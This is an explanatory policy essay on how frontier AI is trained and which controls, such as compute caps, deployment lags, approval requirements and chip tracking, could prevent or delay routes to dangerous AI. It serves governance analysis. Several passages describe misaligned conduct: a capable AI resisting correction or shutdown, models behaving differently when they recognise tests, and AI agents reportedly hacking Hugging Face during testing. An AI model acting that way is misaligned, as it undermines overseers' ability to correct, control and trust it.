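# Which routes to dangerous advanced AI stricter control of training and research could prevent or delay

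## How frontier AI is built and where it could go wrong

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day. These are computer programs that learn patterns from enormous collections of data and can then write, program, do mathematics or operate other software. A few companies build them. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than a hundred experts. Some researchers expect that later systems could escape human control, or help a small group of people kill a very large number. Several of them want governments to be able to limit the development of such systems, from the size of a training run to the release of the finished model. Whether such limits would prevent dangerous AI depends on how it would arise, and therefore on how developers build AI systems.

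### AGI, superintelligence and the moment of arrival

From here on, artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Superintelligence means AI that is far better than the best people at nearly all of that work.

Other writers define AGI and superintelligence differently. OpenAI's 2018 charter describes AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, a definition that *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* (吴, 2026) compares with those of its rivals. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) instead requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and scores models on ten mental abilities taken from human intelligence testing. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57% overall and 0% for storing long-term memories. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and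 colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) sets a lower bar for AGI, the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. Its superintelligence would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and would need perhaps a tenth of the time.

The release of OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 showed how much claims about AGI depend on the definition and test chosen. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI, "For me personally, I do think we're there", and Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, said within days that it had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) points out that neither man named a definition or a test. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which a model must work out the rules of unfamiliar environments without instructions, Astra scored 62.7% under the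 standard set-up and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. On AutomationBench, which is closer to ordinary office processes, it scored 41.4%. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser reports that Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice president, thinks AGI came years ago with the first large language models, which were general though not very good.

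In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) tested the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. He judged it under five families of definition. Only the family based on task performance supported the claim. Three did not, and the claim could not be judged under the economic family without evidence that AI was replacing labour. He did all the scoring himself, using sources from 2024 and 2025, so the result is more an illustration than a measurement. Even so, he is right that whoever sets the definition also determines when AGI has "emerged", and therefore when any rule tied to that event takes effect.

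Cotra (2026) observes in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me* that people who expect AGI within a year or two tend to have a mild version in mind, which makes the interval between AGI and superintelligence look longer than it would under a demanding definition. A government that combined the early date based on the mild definition with the short interval based on the demanding one would badly misjudge how much time it had.

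AI could become dangerous before it reaches AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues separately define an AI that can engineer a pandemic pathogen and an AI that can run the whole cycle of AI research without people, and note that either could come before or after AGI. That seems a good reason to judge a control by the particular abilities it prevents or delays, and to treat "AGI" as a rough marker of progress.

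### Chips, data and pretraining

Building a frontier model starts with ordering chips. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a study of how governments could lose the power to restrain AI, describes a very narrow supply chain. A small number of factories make virtually all high-end AI chips, and they depend on a handful of suppliers for fast memory and for the machines that print the circuits. Most of the computing power sits in relatively few large data centres. Chipmakers, their suppliers and data-centre operators therefore all have some information about who is buying, and a government can block a sale through export controls. Tracing chips that have already been sold is harder than counting new ones, and smuggled chips may leave no formal record.

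The developer also needs data. Its staff and contractors collect text, images and sound, largely from the internet, then clean and filter them, which takes a lot of human labour. Outsiders see little of this stage, though copyright and privacy law give them some control over it.

Pretraining is the stage that uses the most computing power in a single run. The developer passes the data through a neural network, a web of simple processing units. Each time the network makes a mistake, the training procedure slightly adjusts its weights, the numbers that set how strongly the units affect one another. After weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, the result is a base model, which has broad knowledge but does not reliably respond in helpful or appropriate ways. Pretraining is also the easiest stage to notice and interrupt. Few buildings can hold a run of that size,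 and some developers rent the machines from a cloud company, which knows how many chips each customer has and for how long.

### Measuring a run: FLOP and effective compute

Engineers measure a training run in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on a chip. For a common type of language model, guidelines of the European Commission (2025) give the approximation

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is the training compute, P the number of parameters (for practical purposes, the weights) and D the number of tokens, the fragments of words into which developers cut their text. The six comes from counting operations. For each token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition when the network makes its prediction, and in about four more operations when the procedure works out the correction. A model with 100 billion parameters (10¹¹) and 10 trillion training tokens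 (10¹³) therefore takes

6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The Commission also allows a calculation based on the hardware, which an inspector could do without knowing anything about the model. It multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they run, their peak speed, and the share of that speed they actually reach. Suppose 10,000 chips can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and reach 40% of that in practice. Together they perform 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second and finish the same run in 1.5 million seconds, or about 17 days.

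Which computing power counts toward the total is partly a matter of convention. The Commission's count includes the computing power a developer uses to generate its own private training data, including samples it discards. It leaves out exploratory research that leads to more efficient techniques, and failed experiments whose results the developer throws away. This count is reasonable for describing one model, but a rule based on it would miss the computing power used to find better methods.

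Better methods let developers get more performance from the same amount of computing power. Effective compute is an attempt to measure this by multiplying training compute by the efficiency of the methods. For example, if last year's methods have an efficiency of 1 and researchers find a way to reach the same performance with a third of the computing power, the new methods have an efficiency of 3. A training run of 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP that uses them has an effective compute of 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A second improvement of the same size raises this to 5.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, without the developer buying any more chips.

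Genewein and colleagues multiply three yearly growth factors for the field as a whole: about 1.5 for cheaper hardware, 2.5 for larger investment and 3 for more efficient algorithms. The product is 11.25, which they round down to tenfold growth in effective compute a year, though they stress that each factor is uncertain. A limit on chips or on the size of runs directly affects only the first two factors. It could also affect the third indirectly, because researchers' ideas come partly from experiments that use chips. Ideas are much harder to inspect than data centres, though Barnett thinks the group of people able to push the frontier forward is still small enough that a government would struggle to recruit the best of them into a secret programme unnoticed.

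### Post-training, internal use and release

A base model needs further training before it is much use, and this post-training takes moderate computing power and a lot of skilled work. Developers show the model worked examples from a field, reward answers that human raters prefer, and reward correct solutions to problems that a computer can check, such as mathematics and code. They can also train one model on the outputs of a stronger one, which is called distillation. The Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly spent about $10,000 fine-tuning its V3 model on outputs from its R1 model, not counting pretraining. Distillation cannot by itself advance the frontier, because it needs a stronger model to copy from, but it helps others catch up. Almost nobody outside the developer can observe post-training, because the work is smaller than pretraining and easier to mix with other jobs on the same machines.

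The developer can then put the model to work inside the company. Running a trained model is called inference. Barnett notes that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. On those figures, the cluster that trained a model can run thousands of copies at once, and some of those copies can help build the next model. Many recent gains have also come from letting models reason for longer before they answer. This uses computing power when the model is run, so a limit on training alone doesn't cover it.

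The public and policymakers know especially little about AI systems that companies use only internally, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Usually only the developer's own managers could stop such use at short notice, unless a law gives someone else the right to know about it and intervene.

A company can release a model in two ways. It can keep the weights on its own servers and let customers send requests, which allows it to watch for abuse, close accounts and withdraw the model. Or it can publish the weights, after which anyone who downloads them can run the model unobserved, strip out its safeguards and train it further, and the publisher cannot take it back. The weights of the leading open models come to about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Even an unreleased model is hard to eliminate, because training leaves many copies on many chips, and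 Barnett considers proving that all of them are gone an unsolved problem. This is his main reason for wanting to act before training. It is a strong reason, but it assumes that somebody can tell in advance which training runs will produce a dangerous model.

### What "dangerous" covers

One of the two kinds of harm that matter here is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. Keep the Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, a chapter of an advocacy essay, gives a two-step argument for expecting it. First, developers can reward behaviour they like, but know no method that reliably makes a system care about what people care about. Second, almost any goal is easier to reach if the system has more resources and isn't switched off, so a capable system whose goals are slightly wrong has reason to resist correction.

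Many people doubt that events would get that far. According to Cotra, many sceptics expect AI to speed up research only modestly, or merely to keep it at its present pace, in which case no system would pull far ahead of everyone else. In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that current systems lacked the abilities to pose this kind of risk, though models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. The report drew on evidence from before December 2025, which is old for this field.

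Catastrophic misuse is the deliberate use of AI to cause mass harm, for instance with a pathogen or an attack on power grids. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

Barnett uses a broader definition, which counts a system as catastrophically dangerous if it could substantially help to build a harmful system or if somebody could modify it into one. This includes models that would be harmless by themselves. The broader definition is more useful for designing controls, but banning everything it covers would mean losing a lot of valuable software.

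### The position in December 2026

The strongest public models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download, are Chinese and some months behind. If that lag holds, people will fairly soon be able to download models as capable as those the leading companies now keep on their own servers.

The leading companies also have stronger models than the ones they sell. Days after the claims about Astra, OpenAI disclosed a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. The AGI Society notes that an internal model more capable than Astra produced the proof, and that Astra formalised and verified it. An authority that looked only at released products would miss the companies' most capable models.

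Dangerous advanced AI could emerge from this process through five scenarios, that is, chains of steps by which it comes to exist:

- A jump from a large run: a developer trains a much larger model than before and gets dangerous abilities that nobody had foreseen.
- A research feedback loop: AI systems take over more and more of the work of improving their successors, until progress outruns the people supervising it.
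- A safety-cutting race: companies or states, each afraid of coming second, skip the tests and precautions that would have caught a dangerous system.
- Cheap or hidden development: better methods or concealed chips allow somebody to train a dangerous model where no authority is looking.
- The spread of existing models: people download, steal or copy a model that already exists, and use it or modify it to do great harm.

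## The controls, and how to tell whether one prevents a scenario

A government could step in at almost any point in those five scenarios, from the sale of the chips to the release of the finished model. In 2026 much of the American debate settled on the word "pacing", which means deliberately slowing the arrival of particular AI abilities without stopping development. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) complains that because nobody knows what pacing would involve, opponents attack policies its supporters don't want and supporters promise benefits that would never arrive. Nearly all the proposals rely on six kinds of control, which act on different steps in the scenarios.

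### Six controls

A training cap is a legal limit on the compute of a single training run. It blocks only runs above the limit, so a developer may still do any number of smaller runs and use its existing models as much as it likes. A cap is attractive because an inspector can check it by counting chips and hours.

A research compute cap limits the share of a developer's computing power that may go to making AI more capable. It doesn't forbid any particular run, but the developer has to divide a smaller amount of computing power between training, experiments, generating data and running AI agents that help with all of these. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) describes how to measure that share. The company logs every job on its chips, converts the hours into a common unit and sorts the jobs using both AI and human judgement, and an independent auditor checks the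 result. Work counts toward the cap if it makes models any more capable, even if it also makes them safer, though Larsen and Dean admit that they have no precise definition of capabilities work. In the paper's example, a company cuts capabilities work from 64% of its computing power to 19% and raises the share that serves customers from 19% to 51%.

A cap set as a share of current computing power also has a loophole, since a company that doubles its chips can double its research. One option in Westover's (2026) *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* avoids this by fixing the allowance at 10% of what companies spend on computing power at the end of 2026.

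A waiting period, which many writers call a deployment lag, is a period after training when a developer may not use a new model to improve later ones. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) define a six-month lag as a rule that a developer must do its AI research with models at least six months old, or with models no more capable than those it had six months ago. They distinguish this from a freeze, which bars any model above a fixed level of ability from such work. Both controls allow the training run but block the new model from helping to build its successor.

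The rule has to specify when the waiting period starts. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes starting it when the developer files a hash, a short fingerprint of one exact set of weights, with an auditor. For the next X days, the company could use that version only for safety testing. X would start at 10 and might rise to 90. The company could keep training the same weights in the meantime, because a ban on that would tempt it to submit fewer versions for testing, and better algorithms would pile up unused.

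Limits on research forbid certain kinds of work, such as the search for more efficient training methods, no matter how little computing power it uses. They block algorithmic progress, which a training cap still allows, but they are hard to enforce because much of the evidence is in people's heads.

Under an official approval requirement, an authority uses a risk assessment to decide whether the developer may go ahead. What this prevents depends on the stage at which approval is required. If the authority refuses only the release, the company can keep using the model internally. If it also refuses internal use, the weights remain on the company's machines, where someone could steal them. If it refuses training, the model never exists, but the assessors have to make that decision without a model to test, by extrapolating from earlier ones.

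Tracking AI chips means recording who makes, buys and holds them and, in stricter versions, what the chips are doing. It makes the other controls enforceable, but does not by itself stop anyone from training a model. The essay *on restraining ai development for the sake of safety* calls the narrow chip supply chain an important source of leverage for restraining AI. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that even a waiting period needs an audited account of a company's chips. Otherwise, the company could do the forbidden work on unmonitored machines.

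### What the law can stop now

None of the three best-known AI laws gives an official the power to forbid a training run.

The EU's AI Act comes closest to a control on release. It presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" once its training compute passes 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission within two weeks. It must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In serious cases it can also demand that a developer restrict a model, withdraw it or recall it from the European market. The developer could still keep the weights and use them for research elsewhere.

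California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and puts its heaviest duties on those with yearly revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework for handling catastrophic risk, publish a report with each new frontier model, and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. They must also send that office summaries of their assessments of the risk from using their models internally. The fine is at most $1 million per violation. A company could meet the main requirement by publishing and following a framework that permits a very dangerous training run.

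California can also act after an incident. White reports in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is monitoring compliance with SB 53 and has sued OpenAI. Bonta claims that OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, because the company failed to secure and monitor models during testing.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature's original bill would have banned developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Hochul negotiated amendments that dropped the ban. The resulting law is close to SB 53 and, like it, mainly requires disclosure, but it sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents.

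Federal law may narrow what the states can do. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* describes the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft that would override state laws on the development of AI models for three years but has not been formally introduced.

### The main proposals

The strictest detailed plan is a halt led by the United States and China. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. It would also ban post-training above 10²³ FLOP, because developers could otherwise greatly improve existing models. The 10²⁴ cap is lower than the compute used to train models that anyone can already download, such as DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B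 (about 5 × 10²⁴). It is set so low because nobody knows what scale of training produces dangerous abilities. People could keep using existing models.

The same plan would forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak. At 40% of that speed, 16 of them perform 6.4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, so they need 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP and about five years to reach 10²⁴. A single hidden cluster of the permitted size could therefore do a small unapproved run, but a forbidden one would take too long to be practical.

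Better algorithms would make models more capable without larger training runs, so Scher and colleagues would also ban research that advances toward superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. They think the whole package would be technically sufficient today, but they acknowledge that the political will for it does not exist. They also acknowledge that under the agreement the United States would lose its lead and everyone would lose some useful AI.

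In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes a training cap a thousand times higher, at 10²⁷ FLOP, and a limit of 10²⁰ FLOP per second on running an AI system. The second limit restricts how much work a finished model can do in a given time. It equals the full speed of 100,000 chips that each do 10¹⁵ operations a second. Those chips would take just under four months to reach his training cap.

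Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, rejects a halt. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. He proposes five principles for legislation:

- Companies would assess the risks each time they begin training a new frontier model or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
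- Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test frontier models.
- Independent evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
- A "speed limit" would prevent AI systems from building their successors without human involvement. Amodei suggests a waiting period of 60 to 90 days at first, which an agency could lengthen.
- Governments and companies would pace the frontier as a whole. For this he prefers to block the training or deployment of models that reach set levels of ability unless safety and security have improved to match.

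Amodei also wants the government to be able to block releases, internal use and training itself if the risk to the public is unacceptable. None of the three existing laws grants this power. Lifland (2026) quotes and supports the proposal in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei would let states go further than a federal law in most areas and would keep companies liable for the harm they cause.

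How often a government would use such a power depends on the threshold. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* describes a confidential company draft, obtained by Politico, that would limit blocking to models that threaten more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. SB 53 uses the same figures to define a catastrophic risk.

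California may legislate on pacing sooner than Congress. State senator Josh Becker unveiled SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, on 7 December 2026. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) says the package that contains SB 27 includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, but SB 27's own mechanisms are milder. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) explains that the bill combines a cap on research compute with a waiting period, both starting on 1 April 2027. The bill would apply to developers that spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past year and have trained a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. From July 2027, the Office of Emergency Services could limit the rate of progress in other ways or set a minimum amount of computing power for safety work.

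The bill leaves the percentage of the cap and the length of the wait blank, so nobody can yet say how strict it is. Independent checks of the companies' reports would begin only in October 2028. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day or a percentage of global revenue, whichever is greater, but that percentage is also blank.

The exemption for smaller models may matter more than either blank. The cap and the waiting period cover only models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Lifland and colleagues argue that methods improve so fast that a new model just below that threshold could outperform the older, larger models a company could use after waiting several months. The company could then do its AI research with the smaller model and lose almost nothing. They want the legislature to remove or revise the exemption. Their criticism deserves attention because they support the bill and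 have advised one of its co-sponsors, the Secure AI Project.

Several of them work at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose own long-term proposal is *AI 2040: Plan A*. It describes an international effort to pace the frontier, as part of a wider package of policies, in which countries coordinate before any of them regulates seriously at home. The group has since decided that the United States might do better to begin alone. In August 2026 Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, set out four options for doing so:

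- A temporary pause on improving models, for instance by requiring companies to use all their computing power to serve customers.
- Minimum shares for other uses, such as 70% for serving customers and 25% for safety work, which would leave 5% for everything else. Companies would have to publish the code and results of the safety work, so auditors would not need to decide what counts as safety.
- A waiting period of perhaps nine months.
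- A maximum level of risk, judged by independent assessors. Their example is less than 1% existential risk a month, which would still allow about 11% over a year.

They would start with the simplest and work toward the risk limit, using either the minimum shares or the waiting period on the way.

### Risk assessments or direct limits

Amodei would base the timing of a slowdown on a judgement about risk, while the AI Futures Project would for now limit the inputs to AI development directly, regardless of how risky any particular model seems.

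The best argument for Amodei's side is that computing power is only a stand-in for danger. A research compute cap slows a careful developer as much as a reckless one, and gives neither a reason to choose a safer method. Lifland and colleagues, who consider a well-run limit on risk the ideal regime, suggest that under such a limit companies might agree to use algorithms that are ten times less efficient but safer, because that would lower their measured risk. Companies could also move ahead when the case for safety was strong, and use the resulting systems for safety research. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, also supports risk assessment and, according to elifland and romeo, would rather block the internal use of risky models than move computing power away from research.

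Westover's reply begins by imagining a magic box that could tell us whether deploying a given model would cause direct harm. He thinks it would still be a mistake to block only the harmful deployments. Thieves could steal a model, or the recipe for it, from a company that had never deployed it. And a driver heading for a cliff should brake before the edge, even if he knows exactly where it is, because the brakes may work less well than he expects.

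No such box exists. Westover argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to show convincingly that a model capable of great harm is safe. The verdicts would therefore rest on loose judgement, under heavy commercial pressure to continue, and companies would carry on dangerously with official approval. He adds that a company can show its rivals it is serious by slowing down now, but not by promising to stop later.

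Amodei's outline is less exposed to this than a plain system of release approvals, because it covers training and internal use, and its waiting period would apply even if nobody had found the model dangerous. Direct limits also require judgement, since somebody has to decide which jobs count as capabilities work and where to set the percentage.

Much of the disagreement is about what happens when assessors can't tell whether a model is safe. Work stops if the developer must prove that the model is safe, but continues if the government must show that the risk is unacceptable. Amodei's wording suggests that the government would bear the burden of proof. Because the science of risk assessment is so weak, direct limits seem the better choice for the next year or two. Governments could later use better assessments to decide when to loosen the limits. Lifland accepts that disputed judgements are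 unavoidable, but still prefers a government with the power to block a model to companies that judge their own risks.

### Four questions and four outcomes

A control can work as its designers intended and still fail to prevent a scenario. Four questions help determine whether it would prevent one.

1. Does the scenario need the restricted step? If not, the control has no direct effect on it.
2. Is there a substitute for that step? A developer that can't do a large run may find a more efficient method, or let a smaller model reason for longer.
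3. Who is covered? The answer has to include everyone able to complete the chain, along with contractors, exempt companies and other countries.
4. How long does the limit hold? Laws lapse, and better methods can make a fixed number useless while the law is still in force.

If the scenario needs the step, the answers lead to one of four outcomes or a mixture of them. A control prevents a scenario if nobody can complete the chain for as long as completing it would be dangerous. It delays the scenario if the same chain leads to the same danger later. It alters the scenario if developers reach dangerous AI by a different chain, and displaces it if the chain moves to people or places the control doesn't cover. Delay can become prevention if people use the time to learn how to build the system safely, but the control doesn't produce that knowledge by itself.

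Take an invented case. With present methods, a model becomes able to design a pandemic pathogen only if a developer trains it with 10²⁷ FLOP. Every country adopts a training cap of 10²⁶ and enforces it perfectly. The scenario needs the restricted step, but more efficient methods are a substitute. The time until a run under the cap is enough is

t = log(N / L) ÷ log g

where N is the compute the scenario needs today, L is the cap and g is the factor by which methods improve each year. Genewein and colleagues put g at about 3. With N / L = 10 the cap holds for 2.1 years, and with Scher and colleagues' cap of 10²⁴, where N / L = 1,000, it holds for 6.3 years. If methods improved tenfold a year, the figures would be one year and three. The formula assumes that research continues at its old pace under the cap, although a shortage of large experiments might slow it. The outcome is delay, unless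 governments lower the cap as methods improve or restrict the research as well.

If the United States alone adopts the cap, the outcome depends on the answer to the third question. 100,000 chips, each running at 40% of a peak of 10¹⁵ operations a second, would finish a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in about nine and a half months. A foreign developer with that many chips could do the run, and the cap would then have moved the danger abroad.

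In a second invented case, a company has already trained a model with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. It uses thousands of copies of the model to develop better post-training methods, and they run 1,000 experiments of 5 × 10²¹ FLOP each. The company then applies the best method in a final run of 5 × 10²² FLOP, and the resulting model can design the same pathogen. The experiments together use more than half as much compute as the original model's training, but none of the new runs reaches 10²³ FLOP.

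Aguirre's training cap would not apply here. SB 27's cap and waiting period would not apply either, because the model is under 10²⁵ FLOP. Scher and colleagues would require approval for the final run but not for the experiments. However, they would also ban the research. The search would take about 25 years on 16 H100s, so the company would need a monitored facility, where inspectors could enforce the ban.

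The table gives the effect of each control on its own in both cases, assuming that it covers everyone and that nobody cheats.

| Control | Case that needs a 10²⁷ FLOP run | Case that needs no large run |
|---|---|---|
| Training cap of 10²⁶ FLOP | Delayed, by about two years if methods improve threefold a year | No effect |
| Research compute cap with no exemptions | Delayed, because the run takes longer or waits for more chips | Delayed, because the company can do fewer experiments at once |
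| Waiting period of 90 days | No effect on the run itself | Delayed only if the search needs a model less than 90 days old |
| Ban on research into better training methods | No effect if known methods are enough | Prevented, if inspectors can recognise the research |
| Approval before training and internal use | Prevented, if the assessors foresee the danger | Prevented only if the assessors restrict a model that is not yet dangerous |
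| Chip tracking | No effect alone, but makes a cap enforceable | No effect alone, but shows where large searches run |

A training cap can also turn the first case into the second. A company barred from doing its 10²⁷ FLOP run still owns the chips and can use them to search for better methods. If the search succeeds, the outcome may be worse than without the cap, because the dangerous model then takes little compute to train and the method is easy to copy. Capping research compute as well would leave the company less computing power for the search.

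## A sudden jump from one large training run

In the invented case of the pathogen-designing model, everybody knew in advance which size of run was dangerous. In a sudden jump, a developer trains a model on a much larger scale than before, and this single run produces dangerous abilities that nobody foresaw when it began. People discover these abilities when they test the finished model, or later if the tests are poor.

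From outside, fast but predictable progress can look much like a sudden jump, in which a new model is far more capable than past trends would predict. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), a study by the research organisation Epoch AI, fitted several curves to the history of four measures of AI ability and checked each curve against results it had held back. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, driven by reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. On Epoch AI's own capabilities index, the best score had risen almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before. Such progress may be alarming, but a developer can extend the curve and prepare for the next model.

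Sometimes an ability seems to appear suddenly only because no one tested for it earlier. Suppose evaluators write a new hacking test in June, and June's model passes it. Unless they also give the test to January's model, they can't tell whether the ability is new or was already present in January. The remedy for this is earlier testing rather than a training cap.

Calling any step a "leap" also assumes a scale on which each extra point means the same gain in ability. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no such scale exists for AI, so any benchmark may overstate or understate the true rate of progress. He seems right about general ability, but it is easier to be definite about a particular dangerous task, such as breaking into a network, because success matters whatever the scale.

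### Four premises

The argument that a training cap prevents a sudden jump has four premises:

1. Danger rises with training compute.
2. The rise can be abrupt, so tests on smaller models may give no warning.
3. A run of dangerous size needs a large cluster, which an authority can see.
4. No smaller run produces the same abilities.

If all four are true, a universal cap below the dangerous size prevents the scenario while it stays in force. A cap is more attractive than testing here because the jump is abrupt. If danger rose smoothly, developers could enlarge their models a little at a time and stop when the results became worrying.

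There is good evidence for a rough link between training compute and ability. Developers follow it through pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. For each token, the model gives some probability p to the token that actually comes next. The loss is the average of −log p over the whole text:

L = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) / N

A perfect predictor would have a loss, L, of zero. (Many writers instead use perplexity, which is e^L.) Larger runs tend to lower the loss, and *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that lower loss has accompanied advances in reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity.

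Danger also depends on how a model behaves, and the link between behaviour and compute is less clear. On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's record of pretraining loss in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He was responding to a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that companies agree on limits to their models' loss. Kaplan also discussed four models that went through post-training at the same time. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026), a detailed Chinese account of the post, gives their scores on an automated audit of misaligned behaviour, where lower is better. The scores fell as the pretrained model grew, from 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5 through 3.10 and 2.79 to 2.67 for Claude Fable 5.2.

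The evidence is preliminary, as Kaplan says, because it covers only four models from one company. Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, which may be why it behaved well. Even if the finding holds, it is reassuring only about loss of control, since someone who stole a model to do harm would still prefer the more capable one.

The premise that training clusters are visible is fairly sound at the sizes lawmakers discuss. At the chip speeds assumed earlier, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes 100,000 chips about 29 days, or 10,000 chips more than nine months, and clusters of that size are hard to hide. But an inspector who can see the building still doesn't know what the chips are doing, since the same machines also serve customers and run experiments.

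The boundary between one training run and the next is also unclear. In a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Vladimir Nesov infers from the published losses that OpenAI and Anthropic are both probably continuing to pretrain existing models as well as starting new ones. If a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP applied to each session separately, a company could add 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to the same weights as often as it liked. To prevent this, the cap would have to apply to the total compute used to train a model across all sessions.

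### Whether abilities appear abruptly

Researchers have argued since 2022 about how abruptly new abilities appear as models grow. That year, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, by Jason Wei and colleagues, defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. In arithmetic, a typical example, versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on short sums until training reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP, and then did much better.

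Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring was to blame. Most of the supposed jumps came from tests that give no credit for nearly right answers. When they scored the arithmetic by how far each answer was from the correct one, the improvement was gradual.

If a task has n steps and a model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others, it completes the task with probability pⁿ. For an attack of 32 steps, that is 3% when p is 90%, 52% when p is 98%, and 72% when p is 99%. Someone who sees only whether the attack succeeds would report a sudden jump in hacking ability, even though the model's accuracy on each step had improved only modestly.

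The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, has a 32-step test in which AI models attack a simulated network, or cyber range. According to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and a later version in 6. If the steps were independent and equally hard, which they surely aren't, the chance of completing each step would only have to rise from 96.3% to 98.4% to double the success rate from 30% to 60%.

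Schaeffer and colleagues' findings are more reassuring about forecasting than about harm. An intruder may do little damage until they can complete every step of an attack, so a gradual rise in skill can produce an abrupt rise in danger. That is enough to support the argument for a cap, as long as developers aren't measuring the steps or don't know which ones matter.

Companies often don't know in advance what a model will be able to do. Kaplan considers loss a good tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but a forecast of general strength doesn't show which tasks it will be able to perform. Commenting on OpenAI's loss figures, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing advocate of halting AI development, said that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).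 If he is right, a company may know its next model's loss quite precisely without knowing whether the model could break into a bank.

### The Zero Energy test

The most striking recent evidence of a sudden jump came on 1 December 2026. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes how three OpenAI models performed on Zero Energy, a new cyber range that simulates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. The designers hardened the network and planted no route into it, so each model had to find its own. Experts spent five months building the range, and AISI expected it to remain unbeaten for some time, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* (Faisal, 2026).

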